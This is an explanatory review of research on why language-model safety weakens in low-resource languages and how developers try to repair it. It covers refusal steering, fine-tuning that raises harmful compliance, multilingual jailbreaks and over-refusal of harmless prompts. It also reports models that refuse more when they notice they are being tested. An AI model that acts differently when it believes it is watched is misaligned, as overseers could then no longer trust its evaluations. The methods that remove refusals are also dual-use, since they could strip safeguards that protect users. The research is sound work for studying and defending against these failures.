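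Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages in all three models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 4 and 0. Every harmful Khmer request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But none scores above 5, so the model answers them all. Real models have no single cut-off like this.

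To test whether the harmfulness score influences the reply, the researchers also altered the models' internal numbers. Removing the harmfulness direction almost eliminated Qwen's refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages and reduced those of Gemma and Llama to below 15%. Adding more of it brought back many refusals in low-resource languages, which needed a larger addition than English or German. This is good evidence that the low scores cause some of the missing refusals. They cannot be the whole cause, because the models still answered some harmful requests after the addition.

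### Recalibration with a few examples

If the scores are informative but too low, a few examples in the language should be enough to correct them. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. They gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, partly to set a suitable threshold. The method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's internal numbers when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes it when the label is harmless. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas most other repairs retrain the model or edit its weights.

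The table shows the difference between harmful and harmless refusals, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| | Unchanged model | Recalibrated with high-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama got worse until it had examples in the target language, so a threshold that suits German does not always work for Khmer. With those examples, the three models together refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, and their accuracy on general questions barely changed. Given the same examples, AdaSteer, an earlier method, refused 52.8% of harmless requests, and the average difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was only 6.8 points.

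Some results are worse than the averages suggest. In Yoruba, the method doubled the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused, to 87.2%, but Qwen also refused 48.6% of harmless ones.

The two models' remaining failures were of different kinds. Of the harmful requests Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 93.7% as harmless. In 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the request correctly and the method had added the direction, but Qwen answered anyway. A better threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but few of Qwen's. The title's contrast between action and representation fits the original gap fairly well, but it is too simple to describe these remaining failures.

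### Two accounts of the missing refusals

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set of questions that a chatbot should not answer, then rewrote them to suit local culture and ways of speaking.

The researchers computed a direction from safe to harmful requests in English and another in each African language. They then measured how much of the English direction the other one contained:

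$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here r_en is the English direction and r_ℓ is the direction in language ℓ, both at their original lengths. For literal Swahili translations in Llama, the numerator was 4.73 and the denominator was 17.32, so the retained share was 27.3%. In the other 11 combinations of language and model in the detailed results, the share was below 10%, and in six of those it was negative.

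A small retained share is compatible with good separation, because it measures the size of the gap between harmful and harmless requests compared with the gap in English. AUC depends on the size of the gap compared with the spread of individual scores. Suppose the average gap is 12.5 units in English and 1 unit in Twi, a retained share of 8%. If the Twi scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, then

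$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model would separate Twi requests well despite having lost 92% of the English gap. This is the same pattern that Aziz and colleagues describe, with scores that still rank requests correctly but are too weak to set off a refusal.

The negative shares are harder to reconcile with the AUC results. A negative share means that harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The share for Amharic in Llama was −7.4%, but Aziz and colleagues found an AUC far above chance for Amharic in a Llama model of similar size.

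The choice of layer may explain this case. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the direction had its strongest effect on Llama's refusals at layer 10, but Oppong and colleagues examined only layers 14 to 24 and gave their main results for layer 16. Layer choice cannot explain the Qwen results, because the two teams used neighbouring layers and Oppong and colleagues still found slightly negative shares for Swahili. The teams also used different requests, and Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same requests in the same model.

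The teams disagree less about what happens in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think that the models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They measured only the models' internal numbers, so a retained share of 10% does not mean that a model refuses 10% of requests. But the two sets of results for Llama show the same pattern. Its retained share was much higher in Swahili than in Amharic, and Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic.

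Local phrasing seems to have made little difference, since the directions for literal and rewritten questions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (the maximum is 1). However, the researchers calculated both directions using the same set of safe requests. If the safe requests differed from the harmful ones in topic or style, the two directions would look similar regardless of the rewriting's effect.

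### Unsafe answers and incoherent ones

Aziz and colleagues count every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, whether it contains clear instructions, harmless advice or gibberish. The models refused 43.9% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, but some of the replies to the other 56.1% may have been harmless or unintelligible.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) counts unsafe replies instead. The table shows what share of the scored replies to translated harmful requests were unsafe for five of the study's open models.

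| | Qwen 27B (%) | gpt-oss (%) | Gemma 31B (%) | Llama 70B (%) | Apertus 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Albanian | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 15.5 |
| Dutch | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 12.2 |

Apertus got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic requests, so the 9.0% covers only the replies that could be scored, which are not a random sample. Apertus appears safer in Amharic than in Dutch, but that comparison is unreliable for this reason. A developer who looked only at this column might conclude that Amharic needed the least work.

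Qwen and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, both had rates below 1% in every language in the table, and incoherence is no reason to dismiss these low rates. Amharic was their worst language, but the gap was too small for most users to notice. The models in Aziz and colleagues' experiment were smaller and older, so their 44-point gap should not be read as typical of current models.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests models that read a web page before answering. It classifies garbled replies separately from partly harmful ones and from those that cite the page's language as a problem. When closed models read translated pages, 9.0% of their answers mentioned language difficulties. Such an answer may withhold dangerous information without the model having identified the request as harmful. The replies are also hard to judge. In a check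 of 163 replies to Igbo requests that relied on translation, harmfulness labels agreed only 72.4% of the time.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers instead of asking for a written reply, so broken grammar cannot affect the result. But a model may favour the safe answer in such a test and still write something harmful when it composes its own reply.

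Small tests leave even more room for these errors. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, but 35 of 375 requests in five other languages (9.3%) got one. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The gap is too large to be chance, but the test used only one open model and a small automatic judge, and it could not show whether the cause was weak safeguards, bad translations or labelling errors.

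### Models with more unsafe answers in English

English is not always the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested commercial models from five families on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages. They varied the models' randomness settings to get 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to each request. Twenty-two of the configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English.

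This group included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Several configurations can come from one model, so the 22 cases are not independent and the result is best understood as a pattern in certain model families.

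Failure to understand the requests does not explain Grok's result. Only 2.2% of its replies showed such a failure, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from configurations that did worst in English. The English replies complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

The pattern also appeared in XSafety, a second set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. This time the group included eight GPT configurations and fewer from Grok, so which models are affected depends partly on the test.

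Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. Weak English safeguards might explain it in Grok, which had the highest rates of unsafe replies of any family, but not in DeepSeek, whose configurations gave unsafe replies only about 3% of the time overall. When rates are that low, a few requests can determine which of the ten languages has the highest rate.

The kind of request may matter too. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that they were safer in high-resource languages when the requests were plain, but more vulnerable in those languages when the requests were designed to defeat safeguards. Most of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues review found weaker safety in low-resource languages, but their conclusion that it is consistently weaker is too broad to cover every model and kind of request.

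### Why particular requests fail

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of failure, using a model that psychologists apply to exams. They treat each chatbot as a candidate and each request as a question, and estimate the probability of a safe reply as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ again turns any number into a probability. For chatbot j, θ is its general safety and δ is the adjustment for language L. For request i, β is its difficulty in English and α is how sharply it distinguishes safe chatbots from unsafe ones. The term γ is the general difficulty of language L, and τ is any extra difficulty of request i in that language.

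Suppose α is 1, θ is 1.5 and β is −1. In English the other terms are zero, so the probability of a safe reply is σ(2.5), or 92%. If Javanese adds 0.2 to the difficulty of every request and another 0.8 to this one, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. Most of that drop comes from the 0.8 specific to this request, which a single score for Javanese would not show.

This extra difficulty was most common in Javanese (44% of the requests examined) and Swahili (34%). In the other seven languages the share was 17–27%. It was concentrated in requests about theft and weapons and was less common for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Replies in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so testing each request only once is less reliable in those languages.

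Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but poor translations produced some of the most extreme cases. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, which a chatbot has no reason to refuse. Native speakers found problems in 11% of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked.

They also examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is too small to show how much culture contributes overall.

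Automatic translation scores would miss many of these problems. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports an average quality score of 0.866 out of 1 for harmful requests translated into five Indian languages, but notes that the score measures accuracy and fluency, not whether the requests are still harmful. Native speakers checked this on a small sample.

Some of the original English requests were also doubtful tests of safety. Zhang and colleagues used a model to rate the 315 requests, and it rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A chatbot that refuses this request is scored as safe, although the refusal is only unhelpful.

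### A ranking of 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It took the requests each model handled safely in English and measured how often the same model replied unsafely to the translations. A model that handled 90 of 100 English requests safely, but replied unsafely to 27 of those 90 after translation, would have a rate of 30%. The ten models' average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

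This method excludes failures that already exist in English, but it also cannot detect when a model is less safe in English than in other languages. Suppose a model replies unsafely to a random 20% of requests in every language. Of the requests it handled safely in English, it would still fail on 20% after translation, even though it is equally safe in both languages. Some of the measured rate may therefore be ordinary variation between replies.

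The models tended to fail in the same language families. Migone warns that this shared ranking is confounded with degenerate translations, so the languages at the bottom may partly be those that the translation system handled worst. The differences between models in how they rank the languages are more reliable, because they persisted under every control in the study. The ranking of the models is not stable. Nine of the ten models changed places across three ways of selecting the requests that count as safe in English, although all three should have estimated the same quantity and used the same replies.

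Bad translation can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, first automatically and then with human testers. The human testers got harmful answers more often, much more often in Afrikaans but only slightly more often in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had limited harmful answers in the automatic test.

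Migone works for Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps. In a November 2025 press release on results from ten models and 79 languages, Welo Data (2025) described safety as strongest in English and weaker in low-resource languages across models. The later paper is more cautious, and its warning about translation is a good reason not to use the ranking to decide which languages need help first.

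### Developers' results by language

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It found minimal differences between the seven languages, and 97.84% of replies overall were harmless.

By Aziz and colleagues' definition, four of these seven languages are high-resource, three are medium-resource and none is low-resource. The test leaves out Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba and Khmer, as well as Bengali and Javanese, which MultiJail covers. Even the small models in Aziz and colleagues' experiment lost only nine points between high- and medium-resource languages. A small gap across these seven is therefore expected, and it provides little evidence about the languages where refusals fell most.

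With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began reporting the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages. The gap helps show whether the model understands those languages, but accuracy is a poor substitute for a refusal test. In Aziz and colleagues' experiment, recalibration substantially changed refusals in Swahili but changed Swahili accuracy by at most about one point.

A public assistant may also have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, including classifiers that block some exchanges. A classifier that works in Amharic could protect a user writing in that language even if the model itself would have answered a harmful request. To find out whether it does, developers would have to test the model and the complete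 product separately in each language.

Zhang and colleagues independently tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google in ten languages. Across those languages, GPT configurations gave unsafe replies to between 4.2% and 6.6% of requests, and Gemini configurations to between 3.5% and 11.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests by both developers and outsiders may make models seem safer than they are, because *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found that every hint in a prompt that it was part of a test made models more likely to refuse harmful requests.

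## Fine-tuning in the language itself

A developer who needs a chatbot in Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, cannot rely on English safety training to carry over. The developer can instead train an open model further in Chichewa. This allows them to add local examples of good and bad replies, but the extra training can also weaken the model's existing safeguards.

### Text, instructions and safety examples

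Adapting a model to a new language usually takes three stages. In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next word, mostly in that language. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary requests with helpful replies. Safety tuning adds abusive messages and harmful requests, paired with the replies the developer wants.

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) carried out the first two stages for Chichewa and Māori in *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"). They consider a language suitable for continued pretraining if the web collection FineWeb2 contains between 5 million and 2 billion words of it. For languages with less text, they translate each message into English for an existing model and translate the reply back.

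The training data for Chichewa totaled 433 million tokens. A third came from FineWeb2, a third was English educational text machine-translated into Chichewa, and a third was English text, included to keep the model from losing its English. Another language model rewrote all the text to make it clearer and removed toxic material.

The table shows how the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did on a range of Chichewa tests of knowledge, reasoning and translation.

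| Text used in continued pretraining | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.95 |
| Unedited Chichewa | 48.77 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 |
| The same, plus translated text | 51.82 |

Existing Chichewa text produced most of the gain, and rewriting it added less than a point. Removing the toxic material probably also left the model with few examples of how Chichewa speakers insult each other or respond to insults, which later training would have to supply.

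For instruction tuning, the team used questions and answers by native speakers where these existed, and translated many more from English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. The team did not include a separate safety stage.

Safety tuning may achieve little without the earlier stages of training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who found that safety tuning mainly improved safety in languages well represented in pretraining.

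### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Instruction tuning can make a model less safe even when every example is harmless. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary requests and replies in English. They checked that none touched on a harmful subject, then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

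One study fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on one language at a time. Repeated runs and varied settings brought the total to 357 models, including the six originals. Each model received 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language of its fine-tuning. Native speakers had checked the translations and rewritten some of them.

After training on the Portuguese examples, the four-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning the same model in English barely changed its compliance, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. A developer who tested a Portuguese chatbot only in English could therefore have concluded that the training had done no harm.

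The smallest models changed even more erratically. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which they complied.

| Model and fine-tuning language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Same-language requests, before | Same-language requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion), Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion), Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
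| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion), Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion), Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

After Hindi training, the Llama model became less safe in English and safer in Hindi, the reverse of what happened to the larger Gemma model. An English test can therefore wrongly suggest that safety in Hindi rose or fell. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so the training may have damaged the model rather than made it safer.

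The rises are easier to explain than the falls. In each of the 1,000 examples, a user asks for something and gets it. None contains a refusal, so the training makes helpful answers more likely. Some of the rise may also come from better command of the language, because a model that writes poor Tagalog cannot give clear instructions in it. That explanation is less likely for Portuguese, which has plenty of web text.

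Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably show which models had become less safe. The languages with the least text did not always fare worst. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the fine-tuning language tended to rise more when that language had more resources. Irish, which had the fewest resources of the nine languages, also had the least accurate training data. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with 1–2% in the other languages.

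Hawkins and colleagues chose training settings that change a model quickly. With gentler settings, the small Gemma model's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%, so the effect does not depend on extreme training. The largest models in their main experiments had four billion parameters, and the changes were already smaller at that size than in the smallest models. They recommend testing an adapted model in several languages, whatever language the developer used for fine-tuning.

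### Translated examples in Hindi

Translating English training data is usually the cheapest way to get examples in another language. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-billion-parameter Hindi model trained this way at NVIDIA. The largest Llama 3.1 model translated about 200,000 English instruction examples into Hindi, leaving computer code, formulas and web addresses unchanged.

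Another model then graded each translation on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. Paul and colleagues kept only examples with full marks on all five, and checked that each translated reply still suited its request. About half of the examples passed.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that quality matters more than quantity, because 40,000 filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. The detailed results are less clear. The table compares models after instruction tuning with those two sets, and models after both instruction tuning and DPO, with about 100,000 filtered or 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples at each stage. All the models were also trained on the English data.

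| Hindi test | 40,000 filtered | 200,000 unfiltered | Filtered, with DPO | Unfiltered, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions (1–5) | 4.29 | 4.18 | 4.37 | 4.39 |
| School mathematics (%) | 40.79 | 43.44 | 43.44 | 44.28 |
| Following instructions (%) | 45.92 | 43.77 | 55.51 | 57.10 |
| Difficult conversations (1–10) | 4.67 | 4.43 | 4.97 | 4.51 |

The smaller, filtered set did better on three tests after instruction tuning, but the unfiltered set did slightly better on three after DPO. The conversation test used only 40 prompts, and its scores were unstable. Models trained on 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 filtered examples scored 4.67, 4.30 and 4.66. The results support the modest conclusion that developers can discard half of their translated data, and save the training time, without losing much.

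None of the four tests measures toxicity, social bias or refusals. About 5% of the training examples contained harmful or biased content, included so that the model could learn to refuse. Language models often decline to translate such text, so the team used a safety classifier to find these examples and translated them with Google's translation service instead. In most of the team's comparisons, models trained on Llama's translations did better than models trained on Google's, so the examples that mattered most for safety were probably translated by the weaker system.

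This is a risk because translation can remove the harm from a request, as in the Singapore classifier that got worse when its developers added translated Tamil. A model trained to refuse the translated request would learn to refuse something harmless. The Hindi model would have to be tested on harmful and harmless requests written in Hindi to find out whether it learned to refuse the right ones.

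### Singlish replies without pairs

Developers can also start from local conversations. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) turned comments from a popular Singaporean forum and from Singapore's forums on Reddit into prompts, for example by asking a chatbot to continue the conversation in Singlish. They used 25,000 examples to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that other developers had adapted to Southeast Asian languages. Half of the prompts contained toxic comments and half harmless ones.

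Each toxic prompt had the model's own reply as a bad example and a refusal by GPT-4o as a good one. Harmless prompts had only the model's own reply, which was already acceptable. DPO cannot use the harmless prompts because they have no rejected reply.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each reply. Let r be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. With the settings used here, the loss for one example is

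$$L_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)$$

The function σ is the same as in DPO, and β was again 0.1. The reference point z₀ measures how far the whole model has moved from its original behaviour. Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so every example has a loss of 0.5. If training makes a reply about 150 times more probable, r is 5. If z₀ is 1 at that point, the loss is 0.40 for a reply labelled good and 0.60 for one labelled bad. Training makes good replies more probable and bad ones less probable, without comparing two replies to the same prompt.

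Lim and colleagues tested the models on 25,000 other prompts from the same collection. One classifier looked for toxic replies and another for refusals.

| | Toxic replies to toxic prompts (%) | Toxic prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
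| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

They report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The 99% figure seems to come from the share of toxic prompts that the model did not refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%.

The two measures also overlap oddly. If the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, nearly all of the 8.7% of replies flagged as toxic must also have been refusals. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated part of the offensive comment, in which case the real improvement was greater than 83%. Alternatively, the refusal classifier may have counted some toxic replies as refusals.

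Most of the improvement came from SFT. Neplenbroek and colleagues had found that SFT on harmless English text made models more toxic in other languages, but here the examples showed the model how to respond to abuse. KTO's advantage over DPO came mainly from the harmless prompts. When the team left these out, the KTO model refused even more harmless prompts than the DPO model. DPO might therefore do better if someone wrote a rejected reply for each harmless prompt, but that would add to the cost.

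The training also reduced toxic replies on the English test ToxiGen from 19.5% to 5.9%. But the model became worse at following detailed instructions, and its score fell from 78.7 to 71.5.

Singlish is an unusually favourable case because its vocabulary and grammar overlap heavily with English, which gave the model an advantage it would not have in Khmer. Refusing is also a limited answer to abuse. Someone who shares an abusive comment from a forum may want to talk about it, and a chatbot that refuses 99.6% of such messages can rarely help.

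### Harmful prompts written by native speakers

Forum comments contain local insults, but few of the dangerous or prejudiced questions that people might ask a chatbot. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write such questions. The resulting Aya collection has 7,419 prompts in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish.

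The annotators labelled each prompt as a global or a local harm. A request for help with self-harm is global because people anywhere would recognise it as dangerous. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not be educated is local because, to see the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left behind. About a third of the prompts are local, but the share varies from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Differences between annotators may account for some of that variation.

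The researchers trained an early version of the eight-billion-parameter Aya 23 in six of the languages. They started with 100 human-written prompts per language, half global and half local, and had a language model rephrase them until they had 5,457. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. They then mixed these examples with 30,000 on general subjects, so that safety examples made up about 15% of the training data.

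On translated prompts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced harmful replies by 56.6%, and SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced them by 54.7%. Adding DPO improved answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4 rated them better than the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% after SFT alone.

Languages with more web text did not always see larger gains. On the human-written prompts, harmful replies fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French. Harmful replies to local French prompts became more common.

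Aakanksha and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after SFT and DPO. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions they report.

| Safety prompts in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26 | 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

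Training only on local prompts worked best against both kinds of harm. Perhaps a model that learns to recognise a slight against the Badjao also learns to recognise contempt more generally. However, after SFT alone, results from the three training sets were within two percentage points of each other, so the advantage of local prompts needs confirmation.

GPT-4 also judged these results, although it had chosen the preferred answers in the training data. A model trained on GPT-4's choices could score well with GPT-4 even if other judges would rate its replies poorly. Native speakers who judged a sample of the replies found about twice as many harmful ones as GPT-4 did.

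| | Harmful, according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful, according to native speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.8 | 56.7 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 |

The native speakers confirmed that both methods helped and ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4 did. But they rated at least a quarter of the replies harmful after training, while GPT-4 rated only 11–14% harmful.

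### Merging two models

A developer without any safety data in the language can try to borrow the safety training of an existing model. Zamir and colleagues did this by merging, which combines the parameters of several models that started from the same base. If G₀ is the base model, G₁ is Google's instruction-tuned version and E is the version trained on Chichewa, each parameter of the merged model is

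$$M = G_0 + \alpha\,(G_1 - G_0) + \beta\,(E - G_0)$$

For Chichewa, the team set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO and KTO. If a parameter is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in Google's version and 0.8 in the Chichewa version, its merged value is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.04. Merging needs no further training, but it keeps only 40% of each change from Google's instruction tuning. The team chose the weights that gave the best average score in Chichewa and English, without considering safety.

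The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter models on English tests. Higher scores are better on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on ToxiGen as the team scored it, while lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts.

| | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa model before merging | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
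| Chichewa model after merging | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori model before merging | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori model after merging | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |

Merging brought the models' scores most of the way back to those of Google's version. Zamir and colleagues call the scores a close match, which is fair for ToxiGen, but the merged models still scored about four times as high as Google's on RealToxicityPrompts. The 12-billion-parameter versions had the same fourfold gap, although they slightly outscored Google's version on BBQ.

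The team trained the unmerged models from the base model, which had never been through Google's instruction tuning. The unmerged models' poor scores therefore do not show that learning Chichewa removed any safeguards.

The team also ran all three tests in English. The results show that the merged model remains fairly safe for English speakers, but fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English. Hawkins and colleagues' results for Gemma show how far a model's behaviour in English can differ from its behaviour in the language of fine-tuning. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging alone can make a model safe in several languages, and call for new tests based on local norms.

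### Swapping layers and editing attention heads

Other methods change only the parts of a model that seem to matter most for safety. Lemofouet and colleagues describe three of them.

Shin and Hwang (2026) use layer swapping, which copies layers from a safe model for a well-resourced language into a model adapted to a smaller language. They compare activity inside the two models to identify the layers most involved in safety, and copy those. This made the adapted model safer on the MultiJail requests without reducing its performance on general tests. The two models need compatible layers, so in practice they have to share an architecture.

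Soteria finds the attention heads that contributed most to harmful replies in a given language and changes only those. Attention heads are the components within a layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a thesis by Soteria's lead developer, reports a substantial drop in unsafe replies in high-, medium- and low-resource languages on two sets of test requests, MultiJail and XThreatBench.

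Sparse weight editing, by Liang and colleagues (2026), directly calculates a correction to a small set of the model's parameters, without training. The correction moves the model's representations of harmful requests in small languages towards those of requests the model already handles safely. It made unsafe replies less common across eight languages and had little effect on reasoning.

These methods are useful when there are few training examples, but they can transfer only what the safe model has already learned. If an English-trained model does not recognise the question about the Badjao as an insult, transferring its layers will not enable a Filipino model to do so. MultiJail would not reveal this gap, because it uses the same requests in every language.

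### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Local material | Other models or tools | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated examples (Hindi) | None for training | A translator and a grading model | None |
| SFT, then KTO (Singlish) | Forum comments and a list of harmful terms | GPT-4o to write refusals | Singlish and English |
| Native prompts (Aya) | 100 prompts per language | Models to rephrase, answer and judge | Six languages |
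| Merging (Chichewa, Māori) | Text for continued pretraining | A safe model from the same base, and a translator | English only |
| Layer swapping | A model already adapted to the language | A safe model with compatible layers | MultiJail |

All five methods change the model's parameters, so a developer who can only send messages to a closed model cannot use them. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, which would allow SFT and sometimes preference tuning, but merging and layer swapping need the weights. Recalibrating refusals took Aziz and colleagues only 64 examples per language, but it also requires access to the model's internals. A guard model doesn't need this access because it checks messages from outside the model.

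The remedies that need the least local material also have the weakest evidence in the languages concerned. Paul and colleagues did not test safety in Hindi, and Zamir and colleagues did not test it in Chichewa or Māori. Nobody in these studies tried merging models first and then adding a few hundred local prompts, but a developer could combine methods in this way, since Aakanksha and colleagues achieved a clear improvement with 100 prompts per language.

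Using a stronger model to supply the safety examples can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained multilingual models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. When the data included ambiguous refusals, attacks on the trained models succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often, and filtering these refusals out reduced the damage. So someone who can read both the language and the replies has to check the examples, even if a model wrote them.

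### Who decides what is offensive

In most of these projects, a language model made many of the decisions about what was harmful. A language model removed toxic text from the Chichewa data, and a classifier selected the unsafe Hindi examples. In the Aya project, native speakers chose what to ask, but GPT-4 chose which answer was better. When native speakers later rated the answers, they objected to many that GPT-4 had judged acceptable.

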